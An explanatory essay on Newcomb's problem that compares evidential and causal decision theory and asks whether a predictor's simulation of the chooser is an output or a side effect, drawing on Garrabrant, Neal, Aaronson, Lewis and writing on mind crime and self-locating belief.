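# Newcomb's problem: is the predictor's simulation of the agent a side effect or an output?

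## Newcomb's problem and prediction by simulation

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. You face two boxes of money, and a predictor with an excellent record has already decided what to put in one of them by predicting which boxes you will take. William Newcomb, a theoretical physicist at the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first published a discussion of it in 1969. Philosophers have argued over the right choice ever since. The predictor might work by simulating you, which raises the question of what sort of thing the simulation is and how it relates to you. The original debate mostly passed over this question.

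### The boxes and the order of events

Many writers call the predictor Omega. Omega examines you and predicts whether you will take only an opaque box or also take a transparent box that holds $1,000. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicts that you will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that you will take both. You start to think about your choice only after Omega has done this. You then take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). You know these rules and Omega's track record, but not what it predicted this time.

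| | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states several conditions that other writers tend to leave implicit. You care only about the money, and you play once. You have ample time to deliberate after Omega has filled the boxes, because any earlier thinking might influence the prediction. Nothing you know about yourself gives you reason to think you are harder or easier to predict than other people. Nozick added that Omega leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that you will choose at random, such as by flipping a coin.

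In *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Gardner gave most of his *Scientific American* column to Nozick, who had read readers' letters about an earlier column on the puzzle. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve it, 89 favoured taking only the opaque box, 37 favoured taking both, and five proposed some way of cheating. The other 17 thought that the conditions were impossible or inconsistent, or that no such predictor could exist.

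### Two ways to calculate

Suppose you follow evidential decision theory (EDT). You then choose the act that has the highest expected value conditional on your doing it. Write R for the probability that Omega predicts correctly, and let it be the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. The two expected values are:

- One-boxing: R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $0 = R × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: R × $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,001,000 = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

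EDT favours one-boxing when R × 1,000,000 exceeds 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000, which simplifies to R > 0.5005, so Omega needs to be only very slightly more accurate than a coin flip. If Omega is right nine times in ten, the expected value of one-boxing is $900,000 and that of two-boxing is $101,000. *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis, 1979) gives the general threshold as (1 + r)/2, where r is the value of the small prize divided by the value of the large one. If the large prize were only ten times the small one, Omega would need an accuracy above 0.55.

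Causal decision theory (CDT) has you choose the act whose causal consequences have the highest expected value. Your choice cannot alter what is already in the box. So take whatever probability you currently give to the box being full, call it p, and use the same p for both acts:

- One-boxing: p × $1,000,000
- Two-boxing: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is $1,000 better for every value of p, the probability that the opaque box is full, so a follower of CDT doesn't need to know p. CDT and EDT differ only in how they treat this probability. EDT sets it to R if you one-box and 1 − R if you two-box, while CDT uses the same p for both choices.

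A two-boxer fully expects to find the opaque box empty and go home with $1,000, but still thinks that taking only the opaque box would have been worse, because it would have left them with nothing. Nozick explained this to correct many of Gardner's readers, who had thought that a two-boxer must be trying to outwit Omega.

To defend two-boxing, Nozick described a person who knows that one of two men is his father, but not which. Only one of the men carried a gene that kills people in their middle thirties and also produces a bent for scholarship. The son would somewhat rather be an academic than a professional baseball player, but choosing the academic life would give him evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thought it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball in order to make an early death less likely, because the son's choice changes his estimate of who his father is without affecting who his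 father is. Two-boxers likewise hold that their choice is evidence about whether the money is in the opaque box but has no influence on whether it is there.

The parallel is a good one, but it doesn't settle the matter. Nozick cautioned that an easy case can't force a verdict on a hard one merely by resembling it. One-boxers also point out that people who take one box tend to leave with a million dollars, while people who take both tend to leave with a thousand. They ask why two-boxers don't end up rich if two-boxing is the rational choice.

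### How Omega might do it

Nozick left the method of prediction open. In the 1974 version, Omega might be God or a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of your brain. Neither calculation above depends on the method, because R is the only fact about Omega used in the EDT sum, and the CDT argument requires only the premise that your choice has no influence on the box.

The most ordinary method of prediction is statistics. Neal imagines a predictor who sorts people into categories by facts such as education, height and place of birth, and who has a record of how often people in each category one-box. In one of his examples, 80% of the population belong to a group in which 5% of people one-box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. A predictor who bets on the majority in each group gets about 73% of the one-boxers right and 89% of the two-boxers. If the predictor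 instead bets on one-boxing for everybody in the small group and a random 14% of the large one, the accuracy is 77% for both one-boxers and two-boxers. That is far above the 0.5005 threshold for EDT and CDT to conflict, and the predictor needs no futuristic technology to reach it.

There is a little evidence that ordinary data would be enough. Neal describes an experiment, reported in 1992, in which Shafir and Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had used their earlier answers in the session to predict their choice in a small-stakes Newcomb problem. No such program existed, and 65% of the subjects took one box. The experimenters later found a simple rule that would have predicted about 70% of the choices from the earlier answers. Neal suspects that this figure is too high, because they chose and tested the rule on the same 40 people.

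If you learn which category a statistical Omega put you in and what it predicts for that category, however, you know whether the box is full before you choose. Your choice then gives you no further evidence about the box, so followers of both EDT and CDT take both boxes.

The other method is to simulate you. Lewis called simulation the potentially predictive process "par excellence". The predictor makes a replica of the person, puts it in a replica of the person's predicament, and sees whether it takes the thousand dollars. For Lewis, the replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, or a pattern of bits in a computer, beads on an abacus or marks on paper, as long as some mapping connects it to the workings of the original. The process may happen before, during or after your choice, provided that your choice has no effect on it and that the million depends on how it turns out. The replica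 doesn't have to be accurate, given how low the threshold is. Lewis concluded that another human being in your position is a rough replica of you. In the prisoners' dilemma, two separated prisoners are each better off betraying the other whatever the other does, though both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Lewis therefore saw the dilemma as two Newcomb problems side by side. He still rejected one-boxing, and would take the thousand however reliable the replica was.

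Neal thinks Omega can reach very high accuracy only by simulation. Someone's choice may depend on whether an old memory surfaces, or whether a pencil lead snaps in the middle of a sum, and no table of categories will capture such details. To be right 9,999 times in 10,000, Omega would have to reproduce your thoughts in detail, and the room you are in. Neal's argument rests on what he can imagine working, and nobody can currently simulate a human brain in that detail. If you were a computer program, the simulation would be easy, because Omega could copy the program's state and run the copy on a faster machine.

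The two methods differ in a way that matters to what the simulation is, though the difference can't be seen from the value of R. A statistical Omega only consults a list of frequencies, while a simulating Omega runs a process that goes through your reasons and arrives at a choice. Neal finds it strange that Lewis and others described this process so plainly but never remarked that you might then be unable to tell whether you were the person or the simulation.

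### Functions, outputs and side effects

Programmers have words for the different things that happen when a process runs. A *function*, in programming, is a named piece of a program that takes something in and hands something back. Here is one in the language Python:

```
def double(n):
    print("Working")
    return 2 * n
```

The first line names the function "double" and calls the number it receives n. The second line prints "Working" on the screen. The third line returns twice n.

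The value the function receives is its *input*, and the value it returns is its *output*. A *call* is a single run of the function. If double(4) appears twice in a program, those are two calls of the same function, each with input 4 and output 8. The word on the screen is a *side effect*, something that running the function changes apart from the value it returns. Kuchling's *Functional Programming HOWTO*, a guide in Python's documentation, uses the print instruction as an example, since programmers use it only for the text it sends to the screen. Without its middle line, "double" would be a *pure function*, which means that its output would depend only on its input and running it would have no side effects.

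Hughes (1984) explains in *Why Functional Programming Matters* that a call to a pure function does nothing except compute its result, so you can replace the call with its result anywhere. For example, replacing double(4) with 8 leaves the program's behavior unchanged. If double still contained the print line, the replacement would stop the word from appearing on the screen.

We can treat Omega as a function whose input is information about you and whose output is the amount in the opaque box, 1,000,000 or 0. If Omega simulates you to compute this output, could you replace the whole run with its result, say 1,000,000, and lose nothing? Your decision function takes the situation you face as input and returns "one box" or "both". Omega's simulation is one call of that function, and your choice in front of the real boxes is another.

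### Which one you are

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him about the mess. The trail grew thicker with every lap, and eventually Perry realised that he was the shopper. Sider points out in *Perry on the Essential Indexical* that Perry's beliefs must have changed at that moment, because he stopped following the trail. Perry had known from the start that some shopper with a torn sack was making a mess, but he had not believed that he was that shopper.

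Philosophers call this a *self-locating belief*, a belief about who, where or when one is. You could know every fact about Omega's procedure and still not know whether your current deliberation is happening inside Omega's computer. To assign a probability to that, you need an *anthropic assumption*, a rule for dividing your confidence among positions that look the same from within. Philosophers disagree about which rule is correct.

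A choice can also be judged by whether it follows the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to before it faced the boxes. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) discuss this *ex ante optimal policy* in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*. In Newcomb's problem, the policy is to one-box, whereas an agent that applies CDT in the ordinary way takes both boxes.

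*Functional Side Effects*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discuss decision theory, uses Newcomb's problem to argue that all functions can have side effects, even those that programmers count as pure. A commenter objected that simulating someone is an output, at least "depending on your anthropic assumptions". The exchange raises the questions of whether a simulation of you run by Omega, the predictor, is a by-product or part of what is computed, and whether it matters which copy you are.

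## Settle whose function and which effect are meant

In *Functional Side Effects*, posted on LessWrong on 14 January 2014, Scott Garrabrant claims that even pure functions can have side effects. He thinks a common argument for functional programming languages is too simple. According to this argument, functions in these languages act like functions in mathematics, so all that matters about running one is the value it returns and possibly the time it takes. To judge Garrabrant's claim, you have to know which function he means. Newcomb's problem contains at least two, Omega's and yours, and an output of one may be only an intermediate step in the other.

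### Your choice as a side effect of Omega

In *Functional Side Effects*, the function is Omega's, which returns 1,000,000 or 0. You take only the opaque box and find the million in it. According to Garrabrant, the function's side effect is that you take only that box. He argues that if Omega had returned 1,000,000 without simulating you, and you had known this, you would have taken both boxes. Omega returns the same value in both cases but your choice differs, so your choice seems to depend on something about the function other than the value it returned.

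The comparison changes three things at once, however. Omega stops simulating you, the amount in the box stops depending on what you would choose, and you know about both changes. These three programs help to separate them:

```
def simulating_omega(person):
    if simulate(person) == "one box":
        return 1000000
    return 0

def listing_omega(person):
    if answers[person] == "one box":
        return 1000000
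    return 0

def generous_omega(person):
    return 1000000
```

The first program simulates the person and returns 1,000,000 if the simulation takes one box. The second looks the person up in a list called "answers", which we can suppose already contains everyone's correct choice. The third returns 1,000,000 for everyone. All three programs return 1,000,000 for a one-boxer, but the first two return 0 for a two-boxer.

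If you knew you were facing the third program, you would have no reason to leave the $1,000 behind. If you knew you were facing the second, and you normally take one box because the contents match your choice, you would still take one box, although nobody has simulated you. The difference in Garrabrant's comparison therefore comes mainly from the link between your choice and the amount, and a simulation is only one way to create it. You would treat the first two programs differently only if you took one box because you suspected you were the simulation.

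Garrabrant anticipates two rebuttals. The first is that you may have taken one box because you *believed* that Omega was simulating you, which would make your choice an effect of your belief and not of the function. The second is that your choice may have been an effect of the mathematical function that links your actions to the contents of the box, including the amounts Omega would have returned in cases that didn't happen, which would make Omega's code irrelevant.

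Garrabrant calls both rebuttals reasonable, and they seem right for Newcomb's problem. If Omega secretly switches from the first program to the third and you never find out, you still take one box. If you wrongly come to believe that Omega has switched, you take both, so your choice follows your belief in either case. The first two programs also return the same amount for every possible person, so an agent who cares only about the amounts has no reason to treat them differently. But Garrabrant thinks neither rebuttal works in other situations, and he gives a second example to show this.

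### Omega 1 and Omega 2

*Functional Side Effects* describes two programs that both simulate you for an hour and then return 0. Omega 1 tortures the simulation for that hour. Omega 2 "tries its best to simulate the values of the simulation". The first "simulate" in that quotation must be a slip for something like "satisfy", because otherwise the contrast with torture makes little sense. Garrabrant asks which program you would rather have someone run, and assumes that you have a preference.

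The rebuttal about counterfactual cases doesn't explain this preference. Both programs always return 0, so they are the same mathematical function, and neither could ever return more money than the other. The rebuttal about beliefs fails too, because you would prefer Omega 2 even if you never learned which program ran. Garrabrant points out that people can have preferences about things they don't know about. For example, a father who has permanently lost touch with his daughter still wants her to be well. That leaves what happens while the program runs, which Garrabrant concludes is a side effect.

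Programmers would disagree, at least about the term. Omega 1 passes the replacement test that Hughes described, because if you put 0 in place of the call, the program that made it will carry on exactly as before. Some functional languages, such as Haskell, compute a value only when something needs it. A program in such a language might never run the simulation, because the 0 doesn't depend on it. Omega 1 and Omega 2 are both pure by the replacement test, even though one of them involves an hour of torture if the computer runs it in full.

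The test leaves this out because programmers invented purity so that they could stop thinking about what happens inside a call. They ignore the electricity the computer uses and the heat it gives off for the same reason. Garrabrant's example therefore shows that you may have reasons to care about a run that are unrelated to what the program computes. It doesn't show that programmers are wrong about which functions are pure.

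The step from a preference to an effect also needs support. People have preferences about what happens to characters in novels, but nobody suffers when a novelist kills one. Your preference for Omega 2 is a good reason to believe that running Omega 1 does harm, but only if a simulation can be harmed. You might have that preference because you care about the simulated person as you would about a stranger, or because you are afraid that the simulated person will turn out to be you. Only the first reason is about the simulation's welfare as such.

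Garrabrant also had to go outside Newcomb's problem for his example. Under the usual conditions, as Neal lists them, you care only about the money you receive, so the welfare of a simulation of somebody else can't affect your choice.

### Whether anyone is there to harm

On a functionalist view of consciousness, having a mind depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, so an accurate simulation of your thoughts is conscious. Neal adds that its experience would be indistinguishable from a real person's. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) similarly propose that a sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious. They also propose that two beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, even if one runs on neurons and the other on silicon.

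Bostrom and Shulman put these propositions forward "very tentatively", and they name the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block among those whose views they reject. Searle argued that running a program is never enough to produce a mind. If he is right, Omega 1 tortures nobody, and Garrabrant's second argument is much weaker.

Bostrom and Shulman also propose that running the same program twice produces "twice as much" conscious experience as running it once, other things being equal. This comes closer than anything in Garrabrant's post to stating what purity leaves out. A programmer who has already computed double(4) gains nothing by computing it again, and may well store the 8 instead. But if the function simulates someone in pain, and Bostrom and Shulman are right, the second call adds as much pain as the first, even though it returns a value the programmer already has.

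Earlier writers had worried about such simulations as a by-product of prediction. In *Nonperson Predicates*, a blog post from December 2008, Yudkowsky considered an AI system that tries to predict the people around it as accurately as possible. He compared it to the astronomers who inferred Neptune's existence from disturbances in Uranus's orbit. They had to track a simplified Uranus from moment to moment, which is already a kind of simulation. The most accurate model of a human might likewise be detailed enough to be a person. It need not be the same person as the original, but it would think it was. If asked whether it was conscious, it would say yes for much the same reason as the original. A system that tested millions of hypotheses about people might create millions of such models, each of whom would die when the system rejected the corresponding hypothesis.

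Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard was a *nonperson predicate*, a test that you apply to a program before you run it. The test must return 1 for any person and may return 1 or 0 for anything else, so if it returns 0, the program contains nobody. A test that always returns 1 meets this definition but is useless because it never rules out a person. Yudkowsky said he didn't have a nontrivial one.

According to Arbital, an online reference work with many articles on AI alignment, a useful test would have to clear programs complex enough to model humans acceptably, and those are the hardest to be sure about. A commenter there pointed out that the test is itself a program, so if it had to analyse a simulation in great depth, it might create a person while checking for one. A very accurate Omega would be difficult for any such test to assess, since the detail that makes its predictions good also makes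 a person likely.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls harm of this kind *mind crime*. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of his book *Superintelligence* used by a reading group, defines it as an AI containing morally relevant computations and treating them badly. Its example is an AI that simulates humans to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys the simulations. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that regulators may need to monitor and restrict harms that happen entirely within an AI's private thought. The ordinary Omega tortures nobody, but it is close to the reading group's example. It runs a simulation, notes whether it takes one box or two, and then has no further use for it. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem doesn't specify what happens to the simulation afterwards.

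According to Arbital, whether there is moral harm depends on whether the model is a person, not on whether it is the *same* person as the one it models. This helps separate the simulation's welfare from the other questions about it. You could be certain that you were not the simulation and still have good reason to stop someone from running Omega 1. A program might also predict you well without having experiences like yours, or any at all.

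### Replies to the post

The first commenter on *Functional Side Effects* thought that Garrabrant was giving the term "side effect" extra senses. The commenter listed two things that the programmers' definition doesn't cover: you might be affected by analysing a function's source code without running it, and the function might run on what the commenter called "morally relevant causal structure".

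These match Garrabrant's two examples quite well. In Newcomb's problem, you work out what Omega's program would do with people like you, much as an engineer reads a program before running it. With Omega 1, you care about the run itself. Garrabrant replied that he should perhaps have chosen another term, although he still thought the two concepts were similar enough to justify an analogy. When someone else commented that the post had nothing to do with functional programming, he wrote, "Yeah, I regret the language now."

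Another commenter wanted to replace the label instead of dropping it, and held that simulating someone is an output, at least on some anthropic assumptions. If this claim is about Omega's program, it isn't literally true, because the program returns an amount of money. You could make it true by rewriting the program to return both the amount and a complete record of the simulation. Functional programmers often do something similar when they write a function that returns a message along with its result, instead of printing the message, and leave the printing to another part of the program. But a record of an hour of torture only describes it, and you can't put the pain itself into a returned value. The reason to prefer Omega 2 is that nobody undergoes that hour.

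The commenter didn't explain the qualification about anthropic assumptions, but it suggests a better interpretation. If you might be inside the simulation, you might be the one giving its answer, which would then be an output of *your* decision function. Garrabrant had been talking about the function that Omega runs, so the two may have disagreed only about which function to discuss. Later in the post, when he turns to updateless decision theory, he comes close to the commenter's position by saying that your choices in simulations of yourself are direct results of your function's output, not side effects.

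The same commenter imagined Omega running the simulation inside a rotating black hole, or anywhere else causally cut off from you. It would be paradoxical for such a simulation to affect what you do. The commenter thought the fault lay in Garrabrant's decision theory, not in the simulation.

This is a good objection to the first of Garrabrant's arguments, but it can't apply as it stands to Newcomb's problem. Omega has to know the simulation's answer to fill the box, and no answer could get out of the black hole. Omega 1 and Omega 2 don't have this difficulty, because they return 0 whatever the simulation does. The black hole keeps the run from influencing your behavior, but the run could still matter. You could wish that nobody would torture a simulation even if no signal from it could ever reach you.

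If the run doesn't influence you, something else must explain why you take one box. A further comment under *Functional Side Effects* attributes your choice to your *information* that Omega is simulating you. This information may not depend on Omega's function. For example, if Omega told you the rules yesterday, before it ran anything, then neither your knowledge nor your choice is an effect of the run. If the information does depend on the function, for example because you saw the lights come on in Omega's machine room, then the run did affect you, but in an ordinary way that you can include explicitly in your description of the problem. The commenter saw no benefit in calling either case a side effect.

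Garrabrant partly agreed. He thought that your action probably depends only on Omega's outputs if you count its outputs in counterfactual worlds, but not on its output in the actual world alone, since the simulating Omega and the one that pays everybody would both have given you a million. He therefore offered two definitions of a side effect. Under the first, it is anything beyond the single value the function actually returned, so both of his examples involve side effects. Under the second, it is anything beyond the function's whole mapping from inputs to outputs, so only the torture is a side effect.

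He soon took this back and said both examples were side effects after all, because your choice depends not just on what Omega does with different inputs but also on what it does in counterfactual universes. He didn't explain how the two differ, and his earlier answer was clearer. He then wrote that he was confused by the issue and was trying more to stimulate discussion outside the input-output model of decision theory than to present a coherent solution.

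Garrabrant later developed this doubt about the input-output model in *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which criticises traditional models of rational action for treating an agent as if it stood outside its environment and had a known functional relationship to it. An agent that is part of its environment has to optimise something that is "not of type 'function'". A simulating Omega is a simple example. You would like to write down a function from your choice to your winnings, but your decision procedure is also part of the environment, in the mechanism that filled the box.

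### Labels for each function

The simulation can be an output or a side effect, depending on whether you are describing Omega's program, your decision function, or your physical act in front of the boxes. In the table, "stretched sense" means Garrabrant's use of "side effect" for anything a run causes besides the value it returns, even if that effect leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

| | The simulation's choice | The box's contents | The simulated person's experience |
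|---|---|---|---|
| Omega's program | Neither: a step in computing the amount | Output | Side effect in the stretched sense, if there is any experience |
| Your decision function | Output of the call that Omega makes | Neither: a consequence of what Omega does with the output | Side effect in the stretched sense, if deliberating feels like anything |
| Your act here and now | Neither | Neither | Neither |

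Omega's program uses the simulation's choice to set the amount, then discards it. The program doesn't return the choice, and the choice affects nothing outside the program except through the amount. But your decision function does return that choice.

The box's contents are an output of Omega's program because we have defined the program's output as the amount in the box. They aren't a side effect of your decision function, even though Omega uses the function's answer to decide whether to fill the box. A function doesn't have a side effect every time somebody acts on its answer. If you cancel a holiday because a spreadsheet shows that your bills total more than you expected, the cancellation is your action, not a side effect of the spreadsheet's calculation.

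The entries about experience depend on the doubts that Searle and others have raised. They also differ in which function the experience belongs to. In Omega 1, Omega tortures the simulated person, so the torture belongs to Omega's program and is closer to an input to the person's decision function. The only experience that belongs to the decision function is whatever it feels like to weigh up the boxes and choose.

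For the last row, we can only ask what the act causes, because an act is not a function and returns nothing. The act causes neither the simulation nor the contents of the box.

### One function, two calls

A short program shows why the last two rows differ:

```
def decide(situation):
    return "one box"

prediction = decide("Newcomb")
if prediction == "one box":
    opaque = 1000000
else:
    opaque = 0

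choice = decide("Newcomb")
if choice == "one box":
    winnings = opaque
else:
    winnings = opaque + 1000
```

The first two lines define your decision function. A real one would contain a lot of deliberation before the return line. The next block, Omega, calls your function, stores the answer as "prediction" and sets the amount in the opaque box. In the last block, you stand in front of the real boxes, call the same function, and collect your winnings. As written, the program gives winnings of 1,000,000.

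If you now edit the second line so that the function returns "both", it returns "both" when Omega calls it and again when you call it. Omega leaves the opaque box empty, and you win 1,000.

If we undo that edit and instead change only the line that sets your choice, so that it reads `choice = "both"`, the winnings become 1,001,000. By the time the computer reaches this line, Omega has already called the function, received "one box" and set the opaque box to 1,000,000. Changing your act leaves everything above it in the program unchanged, whereas changing the function altered both the prediction and the choice. CDT and its rivals disagree about which edit correctly models a decision, and running the program can't settle that disagreement.

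The program also assumes that Omega calls exactly your function. If Omega has only a rough replica of you, the first call is to a similar function, and a change to yours would usually, but not always, show up in the prediction.

Some ways of stating the problem make it easier to see how little the act can change. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), the agent always receives the box that may contain the large sum, and decides only whether to take the box with the small sum as well. The act therefore determines only whether the agent gets an extra $1,000. Neal requires that the agent deliberate after Omega has filled the boxes, so the agent's thoughts in front of them can't causally affect the contents either.

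A few philosophers have considered whether the act might affect the past. Neal cites McKay, who wondered whether facing a perfectly accurate predictor would give you reason to think you were influencing its past action, but decided that backward causation raised too many new problems. Schmidt argued that backward causation is the best way to view a highly accurate predictor. Nozick said at the outset that he would not consider it. We don't need backward causation to explain why the prediction matches the choice, because your decision function, as it was when Omega examined you, is a cause of both.

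Wolfgang Spohn avoids backward causation by placing the decision earlier. According to Neal, Spohn holds that you have in effect decided before Omega makes its prediction, even if you have never considered the question, and that thinking about it later only reveals the view you already held. This puts your decision in the first two lines of the program. Neal objects that this goes against common sense, since people often reconsider a view and reach quite a different conclusion.

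This is a strong objection against a statistical Omega, which would have no information about your second thoughts, but a weaker one against an Omega that simulates your deliberation in full. Suppose you start out intending to take both boxes, remember an argument you once read, and change your mind. If the simulation is accurate, it went through the same steps, including the change of mind, before Omega filled the box.

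## Decide whether the simulation is someone you might be

If Omega simulates your whole deliberation before it fills the box, the thoughts you are having now occur twice, once in Omega's computer and once in front of the real boxes. Two writers have independently argued that you can't tell which occasion this is, and that even a follower of CDT therefore has a reason to take one box. Their argument depends on assumptions about consciousness and about how Omega makes its predictions, so it works only for some versions of Omega.

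### Prediction as copying

In his November 2005 blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson imagines your mind wandering in front of the boxes. The predictor's arrogance reminds you of Andrew, a camp counselor who once told you off for hiding candy bars under your bed. To see how well the predictor can follow this, you count the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar". There are 27, an odd number, and you had just been thinking that opening only one box would be odd, so you take one box.

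A predictor who gets this right must know about Andrew, the candy bars and the pun. You could just as well have based your choice on some other memory or mood. Aaronson, a computer scientist, therefore calls the prediction "you-complete", meaning that anyone who can reliably make it can also predict everything else about you. He compares it to telling whether a computer program will ever stop, because if you could do that, you could also tell whether the program will ever reach any particular state.

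Aaronson's other premise defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior. He thinks a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. Omega must then be running a copy of you, and you might be that copy. You can't find out by pinching yourself, because the copy pinches itself too and finds the result just as convincing. If you are the copy, your choice causes Omega to fill the box or leave it empty. Aaronson can therefore take one box and still believe that the future doesn't affect the past.

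Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives a version that doesn't rely on this definition. He argues that if accurate prediction requires simulated thought, and the simulation is conscious, as functionalists hold, you can't know that you are not the simulation. He says anyone who doubts that simulation is needed should give at least a hint of how else Omega could be so accurate without influence running backward in time.

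Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box. Whether the friend sees a million dollars or nothing, they will want you to take both boxes. Neal replies that if Omega is simulating you, the friend may not be there, because Omega may not have simulated anyone else. He adds that a friend who is there, and who understands the situation, will advise you to take one box. This holds only if the friend is as unsure as you are whether you are both in the simulation. A friend who knew the box was real would still tell you to take both.

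### Whether the simulation has a point of view

Functionalism mattered earlier because it affects whether anyone can harm a simulation. It also affects whether the simulation has a point of view that could be yours. If running Omega's program produces no experience, you are not the simulation, because you have experiences.

In Searle's argument against functionalism, a person answers questions in Chinese by following a program's rules by hand, without understanding a word. Neal agrees that the person doesn't understand Chinese, but thinks that the system of person and rules does. He also thinks that if the person memorizes the rules and works in their head, a second mind that understands Chinese is present in the same body. Critics find this absurd, but Neal points out that the person would need to work about a billion times faster than anybody can, with about a billion times as much memory.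 We have no experience of such people, so our sense of what their minds could contain is not very reliable. This weakens Searle's argument but doesn't show that functionalism is true. Neal states functionalism as an assumption in his 2026 paper.

He also considers what follows if it is false. Omega might be able to simulate you in full detail, but the simulation might be a *zombie*, the philosophers' term for something that behaves exactly like a conscious being but experiences nothing. You know you are not a zombie, so you know you are not the simulation. Neal thinks you should then treat the prediction as if Omega had made it from statistics, and take both boxes, though he doesn't argue for this.

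The difficulty is that an accurate zombie goes through the same steps as you do. It processes the sentence "I am conscious, so I must be the real one" and, like you, takes both boxes, so Omega leaves the opaque box empty. The premise is true only in your case, but both calls of your decision function still return the same choice, and the money depends on that choice. Aaronson's definition of "you" doesn't mention consciousness, so the zombie would satisfy it.

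### How accurate Omega has to be

A commenter, Wolfgang, objected to Aaronson that Omega has to predict only which boxes you take, and might need to model only a small part of your brain. Aaronson answered that you could choose to make your decision depend on any other part. Another commenter doubted this, because people have limited computational power and can't base a decision on just anything. Aaronson then narrowed his claim. He said Omega must predict your choice and whatever else your choice might be sensitive to, so it creates another instance of you, at least for the moment when you choose.

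Wolfgang also argued that if Aaronson's solution became famous, Omega could just check whether you knew it and accepted it. If you one-box because of a well-known argument, a predictor with a list of the argument's supporters could predict your choice very accurately. This seems right, and it limits Aaronson's argument to people whose choices are hard to predict. Omega needs a copy of the person who counts letters, but perhaps not of the person who made up their mind years ago. To be almost never wrong about anyone, Omega will still have to copy the letter-counters.

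So Neal's choice in Newcomb's problem depends on how accurate Omega is. He takes one box if Omega is so accurate that it must be simulating thought, and both if statistical categories could explain its record.

To explain the second verdict, Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The predictor is right 80% of the time, but you don't know how. It might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. As you reach for both boxes, you expect the opaque one to be empty, because it was empty for 80% of earlier two-boxers. The explanation must be something you share with them, such as a book you have all read. Neal thinks that if you knew what it was, you would clearly do better to take both boxes. Since this is true of every possible explanation, he concludes that you also do better to take both when you don't know which explanation is correct.

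Neal supports this with a version in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody, based on what most people in the population would do. Either everyone finds a million dollars in the opaque box or no one does, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the objection that one-boxers end up richer doesn't apply. EDT still recommends taking one box if you consider yourself typical, because doing so is evidence that most people would do the same.

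The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, denies that what you should do when you know the explanation settles what you should do when you don't. Your choice is evidence about the box before you learn the explanation but not afterwards, so Ahmed thinks these are different problems that may call for different choices. Neal replies by asking whether you would pay $500 for a test that revealed the explanation. You would take both boxes whatever the result, so he thinks you might as well take both now and keep your $500. A committed follower of EDT needn't accept this, but the two sides are no longer arguing about who you are, because the town's library records don't contain a simulated person facing the same choice.

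However, Omega's accuracy is only a clue to its method. Neal pointed out in 2006 that Omega might run an excellent simulation and then have a careless assistant fill the boxes. Omega's record would look mediocre, but you would have as much reason as ever to wonder whether you were the simulation, because the assistant's mistakes would affect everybody equally. If instead the simulation itself were unreliable for people who think of a particular argument, anyone who thought of that argument could suspect that they were harder to predict than others.

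### Copying a brain

Omega can't make a perfect copy of a human being, even in principle, because the no-cloning theorem of quantum physics rules out duplicating an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original. Aaronson doesn't think quantum randomness alone is a problem, because Omega only needs to calculate the probabilities of your choices. But to do that, it must know the state of your brain, and he concedes that the theorem might prevent it from finding out.

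A useful copy may not have to be perfect. Neal says nobody knows whether thought depends only on coarse features of the brain, which Omega could measure without much disturbance. He guesses that Omega could in principle create a conscious being quite similar to you, but he thinks that for some people this being would have a significant chance of choosing differently.

If the simulation includes everything you could notice, such as the room and the pencil in your hand, you can't rule out being it. A simulation can predict your choice accurately with less detail. Lewis's rough replica, another human being in your position, may predict you well enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, but you know you are not that person. Neal finds it hard to imagine a simulation detailed enough to leave you in doubt that still predicts correctly only 70% of the time.

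Most of these difficulties disappear if you are a computer program, because Omega can then copy your state exactly. Neal mentions this case only briefly, because the standard problem is about what humans should do, and he isn't sure the right choice would be the same for an AI. He also wonders whether two identical runs produce two conscious beings or one. If they produce two, does a computer that performs every operation twice to catch hardware errors also contain two? If they produce one, would a barely visible difference in color between the two rooms be enough to make a second? Bostrom and Shulman propose that a second run adds as much experience as the first. If so, the simulation and the real program have separate experiences, and you can ask which one you are having now. If there is only one being, that question may have no answer.

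### Looking for evidence from inside

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a setup that deliberately leaves AI agents unsure whether they are simulated. Before two agents act, they watch a simulation of their own encounter. The simulated agents first watch a simulation of their own, and so on, until the simulator doesn't run another, which might happen 1% of the time. An agent that sees several layers of simulation below it can't tell whether there are also layers above it. This can make cooperation worthwhile, but only if a simulation looks exactly like reality to the agents in it.

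Kovarik and colleagues discuss two reasons to doubt that an agent could be the simulation. One is that consciousness may be impossible to simulate, in which case any agent could tell it was real by noticing that it was conscious. They add nothing new about this for humans. But an AI agent receives its surroundings as a stream of bits, and in principle a simulation can supply the same stream. Many simple agents already can't tell a test from the real task, and a programmer could easily write one that takes this uncertainty into account.

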